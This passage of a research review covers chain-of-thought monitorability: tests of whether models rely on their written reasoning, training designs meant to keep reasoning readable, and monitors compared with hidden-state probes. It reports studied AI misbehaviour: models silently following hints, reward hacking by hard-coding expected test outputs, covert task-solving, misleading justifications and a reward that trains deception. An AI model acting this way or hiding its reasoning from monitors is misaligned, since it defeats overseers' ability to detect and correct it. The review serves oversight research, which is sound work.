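Researchers can test whether a model needs its written reasoning by cutting it short (as Yu and colleagues did), altering a step, replacing the text with filler, or making the model answer without it. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't need the text that was changed or removed.

A changed answer is harder to interpret. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) studied an assistant that decides whether to speak in a group conversation. Qwen3-8B spoke at 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent if it didn't reason first, compared with 23.2% if it did. They warn that removing the reasoning can put a model into a different mode of responding, so the change need not come from the loss of any particular step. Measures based on probabilities are also limited because they barely change when the model is very confident.

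Jia and colleagues compared their own measures with an outside check. They gave two models graduate-level science questions with hints and kept the cases where the hint changed the answer. According to four judge models, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. A measure of how far the answer's probabilities shift when the reasoning is hidden ranked the two models the wrong way round. A measure based on gradients ranked them correctly:

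$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\sum_{t \in C} g_t}{\sum_{t} g_t}, \qquad g_t = \left\lVert \frac{\partial L_A}{\partial e_t} \right\rVert$$

Here $L_A$ is the loss on the answer and $e_t$ is the input vector of token $t$. The calculation holds the reasoning tokens fixed, so information that reaches the answer from the prompt through hidden states at the reasoning positions counts as dependence on the prompt. The measure is therefore sensitive to some hidden computation. But it describes only tiny changes to the input vectors, and agreement on the order of two models is weak evidence that the measure is valid.

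### What recent models show

How much a model needs its reasoning depends mainly on how hard the task is for it. In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025), Ma and colleagues skipped a DeepSeek-R1 model's thinking phase by supplying a thinking block that was already finished. For the same number of tokens, the model did better this way than with its usual thinking, especially when it had few tokens. It still wrote out a solution after the block, so the result doesn't show that it could do without written steps.

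Models can also attend to reasoning they don't need. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) compared how models attend to real and to shuffled reasoning. The difference was 7 to 19 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1, 7 to 15 for Qwen3-8B and at most 6 for Qwen3-0.6B. The two larger models therefore responded to the content of the reasoning, and Qwen3-8B did so even when its reasoning was "decorative", meaning that its answer didn't depend on it.

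The newest models need written steps for fewer tasks. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that, without written reasoning, GPT-6 Astra has a 50% chance of solving a competition problem that is 30.9 minutes long. For GPT-5.6 Sol, that length was 3.6 minutes. OpenAI published these estimates in Astra's system card. The institute cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

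OpenAI attributes most of Astra's lower monitorability to shorter and less informative reasoning. Most of the difference between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol disappeared when OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of equal length, but it remained in two tests. In one of these, a patient's opinion in the prompt shifted Astra's answers to health questions. Even the longer reasoning was incomplete, because it gave what looked like an independent justification for those answers.

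### Putting loss or reward on readable steps

The most direct design is to train the model to write good steps, either with loss on worked solutions or with process reward. There is some evidence that this also affects how much the answer depends on those steps. For example, Yu and colleagues' models depended more on their reasoning when they were fine-tuned on a few worked examples before being trained with the outcome reward.

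Mendi and Bent tested the effect of applying the loss only to the decision. They scored each model with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and weights speaking and staying silent equally.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Answering directly | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.096 | 0.536 |
| Loss on the decision, no reasoning in the text | 0.620 | 0.367 |

Training on decisions alone produced the best direct answers but damaged the model's reasoning mode. Another version kept the model's own reasoning in the text but masked the loss on it. That model still reasoned in about 99% of cases, but its decisions did not improve. The choice of training examples explains the lack of improvement at least as well as the mask does, because the examples included only reasoning that had already led to a correct decision.

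Mendi and Bent also tried rewarding dependence directly. Their reward was

$$r = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}]\,(1 + 0.3\,d)$$

where $d$ is 1 if cutting the reasoning short changes the decision. The trained model scored 0.549, compared with 0.520 for a reward based on accuracy alone, a difference within the variation between runs. Neither version could learn from prompts on which every attempt was wrong.

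Good worked solutions are expensive, and longer responses take more compute to generate. A more basic problem is that loss on the intermediate sum `7` trains the model to write `7` but doesn't stop the answer position from attending to 3, 4 and 5 and adding them again.

### Keeping reward off the reasoning text

Developers can instead reward only the final result, to preserve the reasoning as evidence, because optimisation pressure on reasoning text can make it less informative.

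Developers can easily withhold the reasoning text from the graders, but they then lose a way to correct reasoning that is hard to read, such as the mixture of languages in DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Indirect pressure on the reasoning is also hard to prevent. A length penalty affects the reasoning without judging its content, and a reward for the style of the final response may change the style of the reasoning, because the same weights produce both.

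Keeping reward off the text removes one reason for the text to become misleading, but gives the model no reason to write more than it needs. OpenAI found that Astra's greater control over its chain of thought came with a greater ability to work without one. This design would not by itself prevent that ability from growing.

### Myopic training

Blocking the future-loss gradient removes the direct incentive to prepare hidden results for later positions. If a model can't learn to store the sum of 3 and 4 in its hidden states for later use, training gives it more incentive to write `7`.

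Myopic training reduced GPT-2's performance only slightly on ordinary text but far more on multiplication, and the gap between myopic and ordinary training grew with model size. A developer who used myopic training would probably have to accept a weaker model, and would have to train it that way from the start. Wu and colleagues didn't test whether myopic models rely more on written reasoning.

Even a perfectly myopic model could reason without writing its reasoning down. Training the answer position for its own prediction rewards any helpful calculation that fits in that position's layers. Earlier positions could also still contain useful intermediate results, because breadcrumbs and circuit sharing would remain.

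### Answering from the written reasoning alone

A stricter design removes the question before the model answers. In *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues, 2024), the model writes its reasoning with the question in its context, then predicts the answer from that reasoning alone. In the running example, it would receive `7 + 5 =` without `3 + 4 + 5 =`. If it had written only dots, it could do no better than guess.

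Since the model processes the reasoning again without the question, the hidden states from the first pass are gone too. Only the words carry over. The reward compares the trained model with a frozen copy of the original one:

$$R = \ln p_\theta(\text{answer} \mid \text{reasoning}) - \ln p_0(\text{answer} \mid \text{reasoning}_0)$$

As in Zhou and colleagues' method, training makes helpful reasoning more likely and teaches the model to predict the answer better from that reasoning. A penalty keeps the reasoning close to what the original model might have written, which discourages the model from reasoning in a code that people can't read.

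The table shows accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B. The middle column is for a model trained the same way but with the question still visible when it answers.

| Task | Before training | Question visible | Reasoning only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 19.6% | 63.3% | 57.1% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 36.1% | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 21.4% | 68.7% | 55.5% |
| SVAMP (simple word problems) | 18.0% | 43.3% | 42.3% |
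| Adding 15 numbers | 1.0% | 97.0% | 98.0% |

Scores fall by 3.6 points on average, but very unevenly, with a 13-point drop on MMLU. On addition, the original model listed the numbers and gave a wrong total, whereas after training it wrote a running sum one step at a time.

Viteri and colleagues then damaged the reasoning, for example by deleting tokens. The reasoning-only model lost 25 points more accuracy than the other model on ARC-Challenge and 11 points more on SVAMP, but only about 5 more on GSM8K. On addition, it was slightly less affected than the other model. A model that answers without seeing the question should be more sensitive to damaged reasoning, so these results mostly confirm that the restriction works as designed.

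The readability test is more informative. Reasoning from the trained Llama model also helped Mistral, Phi-3.5 and even GPT-2 predict the answers. A small, old model such as GPT-2 is unlikely to be able to use a sophisticated code developed by another model, so the useful content was probably in ordinary language.

The method guarantees that the text is enough to produce the answer, but the text may not record how the model found it. Viteri and colleagues acknowledge that a model could work out the answer while reading the question and then write a justification that happens to be correct. They consider this unlikely because of the penalty and the length limit, but neither would prevent it on problems that a model can solve in a single pass. The design is also awkward for long tasks. An agent working with a large set of documents would have to copy every detail it needed into its reasoning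 before it could act.

### Leaving the question in place but changing the gradient

Masking attention is a less drastic alternative. *Reasoning as Compression* (2026) points out that in an ordinary transformer, information can pass from the question to the answer directly as well as through the written reasoning. An attention mask can block the direct path, but *CASE* (2026) notes that it does not remove information about the question from the hidden states at the reasoning positions. Hidden computation at those positions can still influence the answer.

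*CASE* therefore also adds a loss that trains the model to give the same answer when the reasoning is paired with a different instruction. After `7 + 5 =`, the model would have to answer 12 even if the question were changed to `2 + 6 + 1`. This penalises the model for using the question in ways the written steps don't support.

Jia and colleagues leave the model unrestricted when it is in use and change only the training update. They tried four methods with outcome reward:

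- The update mask blocks attention from the answer to the prompt while training computes the loss.
- The gradient mask leaves that attention in place but lets no gradient pass through it.
- CoT Gradient lets only the reasoning positions contribute to the gradient on the weights.
- FACT disturbs the hidden states of the prompt and trains the model to cope with the disturbance.

CoT Gradient removes rows from the table of gradients, whereas a loss mask removes columns. The loss on the answer can therefore change what the model computes at the reasoning tokens, but not at the question or answer tokens.

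In the first test, a small Gemma model solved arithmetic problems with a hint that was correct 75% of the time. With ordinary training, it increasingly followed wrong hints and rarely mentioned them. All four methods made it mention the hint much more often, and CoT Gradient also made it much more accurate when the hint was wrong.

To test whether mentioning a hint in the reasoning affects the answer, Jia and colleagues changed the hint's value in either the prompt or the reasoning and compared the effects. After ordinary training, changing it in the prompt increasingly had the larger effect. With three of the four methods, changing it in the reasoning had about as much effect as changing it in the prompt, or more.

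The second experiment rewarded models for repairing code so that it passed a visible set of tests. Under every training method, the models learned to cheat by writing the expected outputs into the program, and success on hidden tests levelled off at about 32%. After ordinary training, the reasoning almost never revealed the cheating. CoT Gradient, the update mask and FACT made the reasoning reveal it far more often, but the gradient mask did not.

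In the third test, Qwen2.5-7B was trained on mathematics without hints and was given wrong hints only afterwards. CoT Gradient did not reduce its accuracy on normal problems or make it less likely to follow the hints. But when the model trained with CoT Gradient followed a hint, the hint's value appeared in its reasoning about 90% of the time, whereas this became less common as ordinary training progressed.

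The two masks needed too much compute for the third test, because the compute they require grows with the square of the text's length. CoT Gradient avoids this problem and looks like the most practical of the four methods, but it still trains hidden computation at the reasoning positions. The largest model in these experiments had 12 billion parameters, and we don't know whether CoT Gradient works in models that can solve much harder problems without writing out their reasoning.

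### Avoiding training that rewards hidden steps

Developers can also avoid pause tokens, internalisation, and latent steps that have no supervision of their own, all of which train a model to compute without writing out its reasoning.

Making a model depend on its reasoning steps is not enough to make them readable, as latent steps show. *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) describes a curriculum that trains latent steps using only the loss on the answer. Destroying one of these steps broke the rest of the chain, while one intact step was enough to regenerate the steps after it. The last step contained everything the model needed to answer. These steps pass tests of necessity very well, but they are vectors that nobody can read directly.

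Giving up such methods means losing the speed they provide. In *HybridThinker* (2026), a recent example, the model adds memory tokens after each written step. Most steps then become invisible to later reasoning, which has to rely on the memory tokens instead. The loss covers the written steps but not the memory tokens, so only gradients from later text train the model to store useful information there. People can still read each step as the model writes it, but not the information that the memory tokens carry to later steps.

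Abstaining would prevent deliberate training of this kind, but it would not remove abilities that come from pretraining, such as the ability to benefit from filler tokens that Baherwani et al. and others found in large models. Its effectiveness also depends on competitors abstaining.

### Training models to say what influenced them

The designs above change how information reaches the answer. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, train models to mention influences in their reasoning. They created pairs of prompts, one ordinary and one with an intervention, such as extra evidence, a suggested answer, pressure to do badly on purpose or an incentive to misstate a fact. They then compared three methods of training, each starting from the same original model:

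| Method | Source of the text | Tokens that receive loss or reward |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | A copy of the model with private instructions to explain the intervention's role | Reasoning and answer |
| Reinforcement learning | The model's own attempts | Reasoning and answer |
| On-policy self-distillation | The model's own attempts, which a copy with private instructions scores token by token | Reasoning only |

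In self-distillation, the frozen copy predicts each token twice, once with the private instructions and once without. The target for the trained model is a mixture of the two predictions:

$$q_t = (1-\alpha)\, q_t^{\text{public}} + \alpha\, q_t^{\text{private}}$$

The loss gives more weight to tokens where the private instructions make a larger difference, so most of the training signal goes to places where the model could mention the intervention.

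The reward in reinforcement learning depends on two judgements. The first is whether the answer matches the outcome the intervention was meant to produce. The second, made without seeing the answer, is whether the reasoning cites the intervention as a reason and commits to that outcome. The model gets +4 if both are true, −2 if only one is, and 0 if neither is.

### How much monitoring improved

Measuring the benefit is harder than it looks, because a model might have given the same answer without the intervention. Suppose a suggested answer appears in 20% of attempts without a hint and 80% with it. By Fu and colleagues' measure, $R = (0.8 - 0.2)/0.8 = 0.75$, so at least three quarters of the hinted answers are due to the hint. If a monitor detects the hint's influence in a fraction $s$ of all the cases where the suggested answer appears, its detection rate $r$ for answers that the hint really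 caused lies within

$$\max\left(0, \frac{s + R - 1}{R}\right) \le r \le \min\left(1, \frac{s}{R}\right)$$

With $s = 0.6$, the true rate could be anywhere from 47% to 80%. The standard measure uses only the upper limit.

Fu and colleagues tested three models on twelve tasks with three monitors. Their score is the detection rate multiplied by the share of negative cases that the monitor leaves unflagged. The table gives the lower and upper versions of this score out of 100, averaged over the monitors.

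| Model | Before | Supervised | Reinforcement | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.0–68.5 | 71.0–75.9 | 70.8–73.7 | 68.7–75.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 62.6–67.5 | 67.4–70.3 | 64.9–70.2 | 65.2–69.6 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 37.5–45.7 | 45.9–59.3 | 53.1–65.8 | 41.9–53.0 |

Every average rose, and for individual monitors, the upper score rose in all 27 comparisons and the lower score in 26. But the range after training is clearly above the range before it in only three cases: supervised and reinforcement learning for Qwen3.5-4B, and reinforcement learning for Mistral. In the other cases, the ranges overlap or nearly touch, so the true detection rate may have changed little. Detection also got considerably worse on some tasks.

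In one example, Qwen3.5-9B was prompted to market an app that secretly collects user data, with an emphasis on how downloads would suffer if it didn't advertise privacy. The original model rejected the deception in its reasoning but advertised privacy in its answer anyway. After training, it gave the same answer, but its reasoning connected that answer to the pressure for downloads, which made the model easier to monitor but no more honest towards the app's customers.

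A more serious drawback of the reinforcement learning reward is that, in the tasks about deception and deliberate failure, it trains bad behaviour along with openness about it. A model gets the full +4 if it follows the intervention and discloses this, but 0 if it ignores the intervention and answers honestly. A developer could avoid the problem by rewarding only the accuracy of the disclosure, or by using self-distillation, which puts no loss on the answer.

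Both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning also train the reasoning text to satisfy a judge, and developers keep reward off the reasoning to avoid this. Fu and colleagues did not test models that were told to conceal their reasons, and they don't claim that the reasoning became a more accurate account of how the model reached its answers.

### Reasoning that has to be written down

The architecture helps all these designs somewhat, because a model has to continue its reasoning in the text when a problem needs more dependent steps than fit into a single forward pass.

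OpenAI's tests of Astra fit this argument. Astra had to solve a mathematics problem covertly while working on a software task. The problems were hard enough to require between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens. Astra could still solve them, but a monitor with access to its reasoning and actions always detected the mathematics.

The argument doesn't cover tasks that a model can split into parallel parts, such as 3SUM, or finish in one pass, such as deciding to follow a hint. The increase from 3.6 to 30.9 minutes suggests that the range of tasks it covers also changes as models improve.

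A model's limited depth forces it to pass intermediate results through tokens, but those tokens could be abbreviations or symbols that people can't interpret. The UK institute found that Astra's reasoning was generally understandable but more compressed than that of earlier models, with more unclear phrases.

### Reading reasoning that isn't written

Hidden reasoning may still be readable with the right tools. For example, Brauer and colleagues recovered intermediate results from filler positions. If such methods were reliable enough, keeping the reasoning in text would matter less.

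Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, compared written and latent reasoning on the same tasks. They used four versions of Llama 3.2 1B. One answered directly, one wrote out its reasoning, and two used latent steps, one with CODI and the other with SIM-CoT, which adds a loss on each step.

The monitors had to detect when a hint had changed the model's answer to the one in the hint. The hints were always correct, because a wrong answer that matched the hint would have revealed the hint's influence. The original latent models for mathematics did not follow hints reliably, so Ferreira and colleagues first trained all four versions to follow them. The researchers then compared text monitors with probes on the hidden states at the answer.

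The table shows results on datasets the monitors were not trained on. The score is the probability that a monitor ranks a random case where the model relied on the hint above a random case where it did not, so 0.5 is chance. For the latent models, the text monitor read the logit lens output.

| Reasoning | Mathematics, text | Mathematics, probe | Social questions, text | Social questions, probe |
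|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Written | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| CODI | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| SIM-CoT | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.53 |

Moving the reasoning into latent steps made only a modest difference on mathematics. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that monitorability depends more on the task and on access to the model's internals than on whether the reasoning is written out.

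Written reasoning helped the text monitor in mathematics mainly because it often contradicted the answer. On GSM8K, the answer disagreed with the last calculation in 79% of the cases where the model relied on the hint and in 4% of the others. The gap was smaller on everyday questions (26% and 7%) because many different arguments can support the same choice. When the researchers forced a mismatch by replacing the reasoning with unrelated text in cases where the model relied on the hint, the monitor's score rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

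Adding a loss to each latent step did not make the model easier to monitor. On everyday questions, SIM-CoT's decoder translated every latent vector into the same empty phrase about "People". On mathematics, the logit lens recovered more useful numbers. Training latent steps to reproduce written ones therefore doesn't guarantee a good translation later.

These scores support only limited conclusions, because the model with no reasoning was almost as easy to monitor as the model with written reasoning. Much of the evidence must therefore have been available at the answer. Reliance on a hint is also a simple behaviour that the researchers had defined in advance, and they had labelled examples for training the probes. Someone reading a chain of thought can notice a plan that nobody had thought to look for, and the researchers did not test whether a probe could do the same. Results may also differ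 for larger models and for reasoning over many steps.

### What developers disclose

In July 2025, Korbak and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, urged developers to consider how their decisions affect monitorability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra still lists preserving monitorability as a core research goal, but OpenAI released the model after finding that its monitorability had fallen. Davies and Bearman take this as a sign that the risk to a developer's reputation may not be enough to make developers preserve it.

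In November 2026, they proposed that developers regularly disclose five things:

1. Access to the unedited chain of thought for qualified outsiders, along with relevant details of the architecture.
2. How easily people can follow the reasoning, on a scale from 0 to 4.
3. Results from several tests of whether the reasoning reflects how the model reaches its answers.
4. How much harmful behaviour the monitoring system misses.
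5. How much better a monitor performs with the chain of thought than with the model's actions alone.

Davies and Bearman found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all report the fifth item fully and the other four in part. The developers use different tests, so outsiders can't easily compare their models. Google DeepMind says Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than earlier models but still legible and informative. Anthropic's audits still find some unfaithful reasoning, though its more powerful models do better.

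None of the five items directly covers loss placement. Davies and Bearman considered measures of optimisation pressure on the reasoning, but outsiders often can't verify such measures, and developers regard details of their training as commercially sensitive. They report that Shah and Dragan call for closer scrutiny of whether training encourages opaque reasoning, and that Greenblatt and colleagues want verified figures for the longest computation a model can perform without readable intermediate steps.

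OpenAI's system card describes the results of Astra's training in more detail than ways to reverse them. The company is quite confident that a change in architecture does not explain Astra's increased control over its reasoning. It is looking for training methods that encourage monitorability without giving models a reason to obscure their reasoning, and is investigating monitors that read hidden states. It has promised not to let monitorability decline further beyond a certain limit without new ways to show that its models are aligned, but the card does not specify that limit.
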